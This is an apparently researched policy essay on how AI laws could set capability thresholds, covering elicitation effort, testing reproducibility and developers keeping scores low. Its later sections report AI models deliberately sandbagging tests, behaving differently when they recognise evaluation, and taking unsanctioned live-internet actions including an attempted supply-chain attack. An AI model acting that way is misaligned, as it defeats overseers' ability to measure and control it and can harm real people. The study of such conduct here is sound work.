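Anthropic has gone further and acted on a forecast without waiting for a test to confirm it. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

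This solves the timing problem, since the safeguards can be ready before the capability is. It also suits a danger that comes from a company's whole research effort, which no test of a single model would capture. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, held the evidence and decided for itself that it had crossed the threshold. A law would have to deal with a company that looked at similar evidence and said it expected nothing unusual. To prove that company wrong, a regulator would need the company's internal forecasts, research plans and early test results, and would have to show that a reasonable developer would have drawn a different conclusion.

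The EU's compute trigger also relies on a forecast, but it is much easier to enforce because a company decides how much compute to buy, whereas it can only guess what abilities that compute will produce. A trigger based on expected capability would therefore best suit light duties such as notification and early testing. It could also require companies to file their forecasts before training and compare them with the results afterwards, so that regulators learn whose forecasts to trust.

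### When a result expires

A result obtained before release describes the model with the tools it had at the time. Pimpale and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and it solved about 33% of them. With the best public scaffold, the same model solved 62.2%. If a legal duty began at a score of 50%, the model would have been below the threshold in the first test and above it in the second, without any retraining.

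More computation per answer can have a similar effect. The simple scaffold stopped each attempt after 50 messages or 2 million tokens, but a user can pay for more. Further training changes the model itself. The EU guidelines generally treat an outside company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge reports seeing fine-tuning quickly make a material difference to what a model could do, with far less compute and fairly small datasets.

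For changes by the original developer, the guidelines ask for continuous risk assessment, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. They do not fix a point at which an old test result stops counting. One of the studies for the Commission's research arm, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*, proposes tests of behaviour to decide when a model has changed so much that it is new. Those could be adapted to decide when to retest, but a company would also need some events that it could recognize without running a test first:

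- further training above a stated share of the original compute
- new tools or permissions, such as internet access
- a higher limit on the computation a user can spend on each answer
- a large rise on a short, fixed set of benchmarks
- a set period, perhaps six months, since the last full test

The time limit is meant to account for improvements made by other people, which the developer may not hear about. It would help least with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and modify. A retest might show that such a model had crossed the threshold, but the developer could not take back the copies. The tester would therefore need to look for possible improvements before release and allow for them in the test.

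## How hard must a tester try to bring out a model's abilities?

A test score depends on both the model and the effort put into testing it. The tester, who will often be the model's developer, writes the prompts, chooses the tools and the scaffold, and decides how many attempts the model gets and how many tokens it may use. The tester also decides whether to train the model further and whether to switch off its safeguards. Any of these choices can move a model's score across a legal threshold, even if nobody is trying to cheat.

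### The token budget

An agent working on a long task uses tokens on every step, including planning and checking its work, and the tester has to set a limit on how many it can use. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, varied this limit to see how much it mattered. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the results for hacking tasks as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a stated success rate (here 80%). Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

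In cyber and software tests, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. A cap on tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones a regulator cares about. One of the institute's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model broke into it when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens.

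A larger token budget helps more in some subjects than in others. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software engineering results by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's results levelled off within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

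Newer models also gain more from a large testing budget than older ones, so a regulator can't reliably make up for small-budget tests, which understate ability, by lowering the threshold a fixed amount. Two models with the same score on a small budget can have very different scores on a large one, and a reduction that suited the older model would be too small for the newer one.

### Scaffolds and tools

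In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) measured the effect of the scaffold by giving five models the same questions with three different scaffolds. GAIA's questions are meant for general-purpose assistants and require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was a simple loop in which the model alternated between reasoning and acting. The second made the model write a full plan before it started, and the third split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

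On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5. The Opus figure excludes runs affected by a software fault. If we count the failed runs as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The simple loop also had a different web-browsing tool, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference.

On the harder questions, Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the structured scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The planner-actor-rater design beat the simple loop on those questions only for Anthropic's models. A law that prescribed one scaffold for everyone could therefore favour some companies, and a developer disadvantaged by that choice would have a reasonable complaint.

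### Attempts, prompts, training and safeguards

The effect of repeated attempts is partly a matter of arithmetic. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 10% of the time on one attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. Testers call the second figure pass@10. The right figure for a law depends on the danger. A hacker can usually tell when an attack has worked and needs only one success, but a novice following a model's laboratory advice may be unable to tell which of ten answers is right. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic reported pass@5 results in its weapons-related tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

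For prompts, extra training and safeguards, the tester needs to know which failures to fix. Guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A failure is spurious if a little more work would remove it, such as when a bug cuts off part of the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. The guidelines require the tester to fix every spurious failure or count the affected run as a success.

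Refusals can distort a score more than anything else, since a model may score zero on weapons questions that it could answer well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also says that refusals can hide a model's abilities. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) says that even attackers with few resources can get around standard safety training with jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards) or basic fine-tuning. It recommends keeping a "low-refusal" version of the model for testing, possibly with extra training in the dangerous skill, but gives no figure for how much that training improves performance.

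### Three standards of effort

A law could set the required effort in at least three ways:

- **A fixed recipe.** Every model gets the same prompts, tools, scaffold and token budget.
- **A realistic misuser.** The tester does whatever a plausible attacker could afford to do.
- **The best current methods.** The tester gets the highest score that anyone now knows how to get.

UK AISI already tracks progress on short cyber tasks using a fixed setup, with a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It accepts that this understates what the models can do, because without the cap they succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon. The setup is sensible for comparing models but poor for deciding whether a particular model is dangerous.

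The choice between a fixed recipe and the best current methods can decide whether a model crosses a legal threshold. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the legal threshold were 20%, the model would fall below it under a fixed recipe of 2 million tokens but could exceed it under the best current methods, with at least 50 million tokens.

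The result under the misuser standard depends on where between the two budgets the model crosses 20%. The study found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. There are about 4.6 doublings between 2 million and 50 million tokens, so each adds about 5.4 points:

5 + 5.4 × log₂(budget ÷ 2 million) = 20, which gives a budget of about 14 million tokens

With a limit of 50 million tokens, the institute's runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60, which most attackers could afford. In this example, then, the model passes under the fixed recipe but fails under both the misuser standard and the best current methods.

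The two stricter standards would give different answers when raising a model's score takes scarce skill as well as money. A month of work by people who know how to train large models is routine for a leading developer, but most criminals could not arrange it. Criminals would also need access to the model's weights (its internal parameters) or to a service that let them fine-tune it.

### What each standard costs

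| Standard | Cost and time | What a company knows in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe | Mostly computing; probably days | Exactly which test it will face |
| Realistic misuser | Computing, engineering and a study of likely attackers | The test, if the regulator specifies the attacker |
| Best current methods | The largest budgets and weeks of engineering | Very little, because methods keep improving |

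Computing is cheap for short tasks. A suite of 100 tasks with five attempts at each would cost about $5,000 at the institute's average of $10 a run. Tasks that would take a person weeks are more expensive to test. If the $60 run had used its whole budget of a billion tokens, it would have cost about $1,200 at the same price per token, and 500 such runs would cost $600,000. A large developer could pay that, but a small one would struggle, and so might an underfunded regulator that wanted to repeat the test.

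Testers may find skilled labour harder to get than money. Starace notes that METR, in its work on time horizons, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and did less tuning for the rest. A law that required testers to use the best current methods would demand at least two to three engineer-weeks of work on every model near the threshold.

The best-methods standard is also the least certain. A model that crosses the threshold has shown the ability, but when a model stays below it, the testers may just not have found the right approach. So the law would need a rule for when testers can stop looking.

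A tester could raise the budget until the score stops improving. UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" along these lines. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a score can also level off because the test set-up limits the number of turns or the running time. A regulator would have to check those limits before accepting that a model could do no better.

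METR judges whether testers have tried hard enough by the work they have done. Testers practise on one set of tasks and keep another for the final score. They may stop practising once they have fixed all the spurious failures and dealt with every other major type, or once they have dealt with the five most important causes if new kinds of failure keep appearing. An outsider can check this from the transcripts. The testers also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally another team later tries to prove them wrong.

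METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way. The declaration is still the most useful idea here for a lawmaker, because a regulator might well find an internal message showing that the company knew of a better method, whereas it can almost never prove that the company missed the best possible one.

### What existing guidance requires

The EU has the strongest wording, in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act. For full risk assessments, Appendix 3.2 (reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Testers must at least match what relevant misusers could do, and also match the tools and scaffolds that the company expects people to use with the model.

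The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as whatever the providers of these models accept as best. A company therefore has to do better than its peers' accepted methods, but the Code doesn't specify by how much. It lists techniques, including fine-tuning and adapting the amount of computation, but sets no token budget, number of attempts or amount of training.

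Appendix 3.4 of the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests and gives testers access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. But the lighter tests that companies run throughout development do not have to follow Appendix 3, and the Code sets no standard for how hard testers must try in them. These tests are the closest thing in the Code to a capability trigger, because their results can lead to a full assessment.

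American guidance is voluntary too, and more modest. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced a draft from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers only benchmarks that a computer can run and score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, built on it in July. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network tells testers to use separate questions for tuning prompts and for the final score, typically 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the score. Otherwise, testers may tune the prompts to the scored questions and overstate the model's ability.

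The network also asks testers to record the reasoning effort, the scoring method and whether the safeguards were on. An auditor could easily check all of that. But the document does not specify how much effort is enough, so two testers could follow every instruction and stop at budgets that differ by a factor of 20. It also excludes tests of agents, for which budgets and scaffolds matter most.

The Frontier Model Forum favours the misuser standard. It wants testers to match what relevant attackers could realistically achieve, add a margin for techniques discovered later, and treat results as valid for a limited time. It sets no figure for the attackers' resources or the margin. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Forum concedes that developers' elicitation methods are not standardized, which makes their results hard to compare.

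Companies have not filled the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company's policy tied its testing effort to attackers' resources but did not specify those resources. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined the reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. None fully described how the testers had elicited the model's abilities, so an outsider could not judge whether they had tried hard enough.

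None of these documents is precise enough to settle a borderline case. But the Commission could cite specific wording in the EU Code against a careless developer, such as one that tested only the version of its model that refuses dangerous requests, or allowed three days for a complex assessment. The requirement about expected use is probably the easiest to enforce, because a regulator can compare the tools in the test with the tools in the company's own product.

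The misuser requirement could become just as concrete if the Code described the misuser, as it already describes the outside attackers that companies must protect their models against. Those attackers are roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Using the same description for elicitation would give testers a staff, a deadline and a budget. At about $10 a run, €1 million would pay for around 100,000 attempts at UK AISI's hacking tasks.

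## Do different testers get the same result?

Even if a law fixed the token budget, the scaffold and the number of attempts, two testers could get different scores for the same model. A laboratory may fail to reproduce its own result when it repeats a test with the same set-up. A second laboratory may follow the first one's instructions and fail to reproduce the result. Or the two may use different tests of the same ability, such as two sets of hacking tasks, and reach opposite conclusions.

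A law mainly needs results that another laboratory can reproduce. The developer, the regulator and an expert witness may each run the test, and they must agree on whether the model crosses the legal threshold, even if their exact scores differ. This requires each laboratory to be able to repeat its own results. Different tests also need to agree if the law names an ability, as the EU AI Act does, because otherwise each side can choose the test that suits it. This matters less when the law names a specific test, since a company then gains little by citing another.

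### Sampling error

A test contains only a sample of the tasks that call on an ability, so a model can be lucky or unlucky in the tasks it gets. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on such a sample and the model's true success rate over all tasks of that kind. For a true success rate p and n independent tasks, it is:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose the legal line is 50%, the model's true success rate is 53% and the test has 200 tasks:

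√(0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

The model is 3 points over the 50% line, which is less than one standard error, so it will score below the line about one time in five. If the regulator and the company each drew their own 200 tasks, their results would fall on opposite sides of the line about a third of the time, even if neither made a mistake.

Cutting the risk of a wrong "below" to 5% takes about 750 tasks. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, so the number climbs steeply for models close to the line:

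| True success rate | Chance of scoring below 50% with 200 tasks | Tasks needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 39% | about 6,800 |
| 53% | 20% | about 750 |
| 55% | 8% | about 270 |
| 60% | 0.2% | about 65 |

A test can easily include 750 multiple-choice questions, but 750 attempts at long agent tasks would cost about $900,000, at the earlier estimate of about $1,200 for an attempt that uses a billion tokens. Somebody would also have to write 750 different tasks and check that each one can be solved. Cybench, the hacking benchmark, has only 40 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points for a model that scores near 50%.

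Testers often try to make up for a small set of tasks by running each task several times. This averages out chance variation in the model's results on each task, but not the variation that comes from which tasks are in the set. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a set of hacking tests, the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts per task, and running ten made little further difference.

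A legislature could avoid part of the problem by setting the line on a fixed set of questions. NIST's statistical guidance, AI 800-3, calls a model's accuracy on such a set "benchmark accuracy" and its accuracy across the larger population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". If the law set the line at 50% on 200 named questions, the choice of questions would no longer count as error, and only the randomness in the model's answers would remain. Scores would be steadier, but they would be evidence about those 200 questions only. A law concerned with what a model can do in the world needs generalized accuracy, which is the measure the table applies to.

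NIST recommends estimating the uncertainty with a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each question. In simulations and in tests of 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks, this method quantified the uncertainty more efficiently than simpler ones. This efficiency would be most useful to a regulator who can run only a few dozen long tasks.

### One benchmark, several scores

The best evidence on whether laboratories agree comes from a pilot in late 2024, in which American, British and Singaporean government institutes each tested Llama 3.1-405B on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) describes the pilot in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The benchmarks included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading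 test with some unanswerable questions.

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

(An F1 score penalizes both wrong answers and missed ones.)

These gaps are too large to be due to chance, because the British and American teams put their margins of error at 0.6 points or less. On SQuAD2.0, the US team got a higher score because it had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompts, while the other two teams gave the model basic instructions. If a law had set a threshold of 80, only the US team's result would have put the model over it.

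The mathematics result is more worrying for a lawmaker, because the teams had tried to run the same test. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The scores still differed by more than 5 points. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to two details: how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and how long the model's output could be. Singapore then reran the test and came within 0.2 points of the US.

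So competent testers can agree closely, at least on an easy benchmark and a model they can all download. But these teams met every week and wanted to find the mistake. A company and a regulator in a legal dispute would have less reason to help each other, so a law would need to require both to hand over code and transcripts.

Private testers have the same problem. Epoch AI concludes that any two scores on a benchmark are hard to compare because testers differ in how they set it up and access the model. According to The Decoder's account of that work, popular software packages for running GPQA-diamond, the set of hard science questions, use different prompts and default temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words). The same model scored from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. In the formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed to the Commission, a 6-point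 change on GPQA-diamond moves a model's total by 0.20, and the example threshold is 0.99.

The gap can be wider when one of the testers is the developer. In 2024, Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA-diamond, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the difference to settings but could not identify which ones, because people who publish scores often leave out the prompt and temperature.

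Test results can also depend on which company hosts the model. The best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to save computing power. Answers can also vary from run to run, even at a temperature of zero, which should remove randomness.

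### Disagreement about grading

The network's next two exercises covered harder material but divided the work differently. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports an exercise from February 2025 in which Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform, while other members translated prompts and graded answers. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues reviewed the published record of all three exercises and found no sign that Canada or Kenya had run a model in any of them. When only one institute runs the model, an exercise can show whether people agree on what counts as a pass, but not whether a second institute would get the same score.

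The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. Others were innocent, but either the agent had to read a file or web page containing a malicious instruction, or the request was so vague that a careless agent might leak data. Human graders and two other AI models marked each attempt.

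UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that one AI judge disagreed with the human graders on about 23% of tasks on average, and the other on about 28%. The rates varied by language, from 15% to 36% for the first judge and from 23% to 41% for the second. The paper advises that such judges can't yet reliably replace people for this work. The judges were usually more lenient than the human graders. For example, when an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, human graders failed it for going along with the request, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished.

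Errors that mostly go in one direction are a bigger problem for a threshold than random errors. Suppose an AI judge disagrees with people on 23% of tasks, and is more lenient than they are in four out of five of those disagreements. Replacing the people with the judge would then raise the pass rate by about 14 percentage points, and adding more tasks would not correct this.

Human graders sometimes disagreed with each other too. They differed over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and some forced a pass or fail on tasks that others marked as impossible to assess. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), in a follow-up joint test of how agents handle sensitive data, also cite differing opinions about a task and its context as a source of inconsistent grading.

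Hacking tests largely avoid this because a computer can check whether the agent has found a hidden string of text, but they have other faults. In the hacking part of the third exercise, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two openly released models, with ten attempts at each task. One task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which alone caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The faults could therefore have lowered the two scores by different amounts, and a regulator could not correct for that by moving a single threshold.

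Seah and colleagues recommend that testers check that every task is solvable, try out settings on a few tasks first and report confidence intervals. Their own account shows how easy it is to make errors, because they report in the detailed analysis that a higher temperature worsened Model E's results and did not affect Model F's, but report the reverse in the summary of findings.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) reports that the network's members have since agreed on general principles, including that evaluations should be "in principle, repeatable" and should state their uncertainty. The July guide adds practical advice, such as working out in advance how many questions a test needs. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't specify how close two testers' scores must be. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice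 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says further guidance will pay particular attention to agents. As of November, Adan and colleagues had found no published network exercise after the third.

### Different tests of the same ability

In the hacking tests, the settings mattered less than the choice of benchmark. In one set of runs with the basic prompt, Model E solved 67.5% of tasks on Intercode, a set of 79 hacking exercises, and 10.5% on Cybench. Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. A law that applied to any model that "can complete most hacking tasks" would cover both models if they were tested on Intercode, but neither if they were tested on Cybench.

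The two benchmarks did agree that Model E was better, and Epoch AI found a similar tendency to agree on rankings across 17 benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order, and it was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. Different tests are therefore more likely to agree on which models are the most advanced, which is the comparison the EU AI Act uses, than on whether a model has reached a fixed level. Even with a correlation of 0.79, though, two models near the cutoff could swap places from one test to another.

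When two tests disagree, the law needs a basis for choosing between them. That depends on construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that policy can lack a sound basis when people don't recognize that a test's tasks are only weakly linked to the ability they stand for. It also offers a checklist for benchmark designers. NIST says that many evaluators don't state precisely what they measured, let alone show that the measurement is valid.

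Different laboratories could reproduce a score and all draw the same wrong conclusion from it. In the third network exercise, Model B's pass rate on tasks about sensitive information was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English, so it looked safer in Farsi. The Canadian team that analysed the Farsi results found that the agents often failed to operate the translated tools, and concluded that they were less able to carry out harmful instructions rather than more careful. The team expects such models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

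Capability tests can also overestimate a model's ability. A model may score well without having the ability being tested if it finds the answers online or in a solution file left in the test environment. The network's guide recommends reading transcripts to catch this, and notes that the EU Code already requires companies to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible. The AI Office could therefore ask a company what its model scored and why the chosen tasks represent the ability.

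### Laboratories, reference samples and tolerances

Other fields have dealt with legal limits and imperfect measurements for decades. In England and Wales, the limit for drivers is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath. The police take two readings on an approved machine, use the lower one and normally charge a driver only if it is 40 or higher. Laboratories that test blood or food can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard that covers their staff, methods and equipment. They check their instruments against reference samples with known contents, and many join schemes in which an organizer sends the same sample to every laboratory and compares their results.

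AI testing has only partial equivalents. No scheme appears to accredit laboratories to test models for dangerous capabilities. The closest standard Adan and colleagues identify is the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, such as enough access, time and freedom to choose methods. An evaluation could meet all of these conditions and still produce the wrong score. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, the bill's licensed assessors could eventually fill the role of accredited laboratories.

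NIST has started a programme that resembles the use of blind reference samples. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes it as standardized, independent testing on data the models have not seen. But ExecutiveGov reports that the first phase has three tasks, all in image analysis, and accepts very few outside models. None of these tasks resembles a test for weapons or hacking skills.

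A tolerance would be the easiest of these to write into law. With 200 tasks and a threshold of 50%, a margin of 5.8 points limits wrongful findings to about 5%, so a regulator who copied the drink-driving rule would act only on scores of 56% or more. This protects developers, but the regulator would miss a model with a true success rate of 53% about four times out of five. For a light duty, such as further testing, the law could instead subtract the margin from the threshold and apply the duty from 44%.

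That margin covers only chance variation. Differences in set-up moved scores by as much as 9 points in the 2024 pilot, and setting a tolerance for them would require many laboratories to test the same model. An openly released model would make a good reference sample, since every laboratory can keep an identical copy. A law could require testers to reproduce the reference model's agreed score before they test anything new. The reference model would need replacing regularly, because a laboratory can test an old model correctly and still miss what a newer one can do with more tokens and better tools.

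## Can a developer keep a score below the line?

A company that sells a model wants high scores to advertise, but a legal threshold gives it a reason to want a low score, at least when the model is close to the threshold and the duty that applies above it is expensive.

A developer's motive to score low for regulators can conflict with its motive to score high for customers. Customers pay for skill at coding and mathematics, so a company that reported a poor coding score to a regulator would have trouble explaining a better score on its website. But no company advertises that its model is good at helping people make pathogens, so it loses no sales by scoring badly on a weapons test. Hacking falls in between, because security firms will pay for it.

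There seems to be no public case of a developer lowering a score to escape a legal duty. Developers have had little reason to try, because the legal thresholds in force are mostly based on compute and revenue. Their own safety policies do contain capability thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects companies to act on an obviously risky model even if it technically stays below a threshold, but to change or otherwise ignore a threshold that a model crosses in a seemingly harmless way. A company can't change a threshold in a statute, so it would have more reason to lower the score instead.

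| What goes wrong | Effect on the score | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The company submits a weaker version | Lower | Comparing the tested model with those in use |
| The company reports only some results | Lower or higher | A complete log of test runs |
| The testers make little effort | Lower | Transcripts and token budgets |
| The training data contain the test | Higher | Fresh questions |
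| Training hides an ability | Lower | Training records, further training |
| The model recognizes the test | Lower or higher | Its reasoning, its record in real use |

### Choosing the version and the result

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the leaderboard let a few companies test several versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tried 27 versions before it released Llama 4. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that means winning about 64% of head-to-head votes.

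Selection works just as well in the other direction. Take the earlier example of a model with a true success rate of 53% and a legal line at 50%. On 200 tasks it scores below the line about one time in five. If its developer ran the test ten times, with new tasks each time, the chance of at least one score below the line would be:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

A developer could keep its score below the line by submitting only the lowest of its test results, without falsifying anything. A law could prevent this by requiring developers to register each test before running it and report every result. Alternatively, the regulator could run the test that determines the official score.

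A company also chooses which version to test. By the time of release it may have dozens of checkpoints and a stronger model that only its staff use. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, could not reliably judge GPT-4's risky abilities. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the center's conclusion that to do so it would need to test the final version and fine-tune the model itself. Access has since improved, and in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reports giving outside testers both early checkpoints and final launch candidates of its o3 model.

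Even a perfect test of a model's final version can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is another reason for a capability trigger to cover internal use.

### Scores that are too high

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, usually raises scores. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new questions to match GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on these, though the leading models' scores barely changed. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, partly because leading models could reproduce the original fixes for some of its bugs. Cheating during a test can also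 inflate scores, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

These errors are more likely to push a harmless model over the line than to keep a dangerous one below it, but they can still help a company that wants its model to stay below. The company can argue that a high score reflects memory instead of ability, and the regulator would need fresh or secret questions to rebut that. Under the EU's relative definition, inflated scores for rival models would also make "the most advanced" models look further ahead than they are.

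### Training and sandbagging

Developers sometimes have good reasons to train a model in ways that lower a dangerous capability, and a law should encourage this. But it is hard to tell whether the capability is gone or only hidden. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered the training data for safety. The filtering was effective and selective, but its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

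Sandbagging means scoring below true ability on a test, whether the developer or the model causes it. Models have done it in experiments. In 2024, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did worse at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the ability. But in ordinary testing of GPT-5, an automated review of the model's reasoning helped show that it was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

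That kind of check depends on seeing the model's private reasoning, because its visible answers may not match it. In a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos Preview was given a history in which it had already reasoned about sabotage. When it continued the sabotage, its reasoning and output disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Claude models.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether sandbagging can be detected. One team fine-tuned five models, some of them to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models. The second team could not do so reliably, whether it studied the models' answers, their internal workings or their response to more training. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging,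 so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been.

Those false alarms matter a great deal if the regulator wants to accuse someone of cheating, but much less for a trigger, which only needs to establish whether the model has the ability. If training on one demonstration brings out a dangerous skill, someone who wants to misuse the model and can fine-tune it could probably bring it out too. A law could therefore require the same brief training for every model near the line and use the score afterwards, without the regulator having to decide why the first score was low. The evidence for this comes from models that researchers had altered on purpose, and a model that learned to sandbag by itself might be harder to correct.

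A company's assurance that its model could not be sandbagging is not enough. Anthropic argued in 2025 that its efforts to train Claude Opus 4 to be reliable would make sandbagging very difficult. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) replied that Anthropic had not described that training in enough detail. If the training focused on short tasks, for example, the model might still be able to underperform on long ones.

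### Models that recognize a test

A model that suspects a test may behave differently from one that thinks its work is real. Testers cannot always tell which it believes, as an accident in July 2026 showed. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was testing hacking ability with open internet access and some safety filters off. In its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the institute counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on. The institute could not tell how far the model knew that it was acting against real people.

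The same uncertainty affects planned tests. UK AISI treats models' ability to recognize tests as an important limitation of its work on sabotage, since a model may behave well only because it realizes it is being evaluated.

Counting a model's remarks about being tested is a crude way to measure how often it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports about 30% more such remarks from Claude Mythos Preview than from Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributes the rise mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it.

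A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of what it chooses to do than for tests of what it can do. A model that recognizes a hacking exam may try harder. Its score falls only if it also has a reason to do badly, and a legal threshold could give it one if it has learned that a high score brings restrictions.

### The Volkswagen case

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. During a test, the software ran the emissions controls in full. On the road, it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

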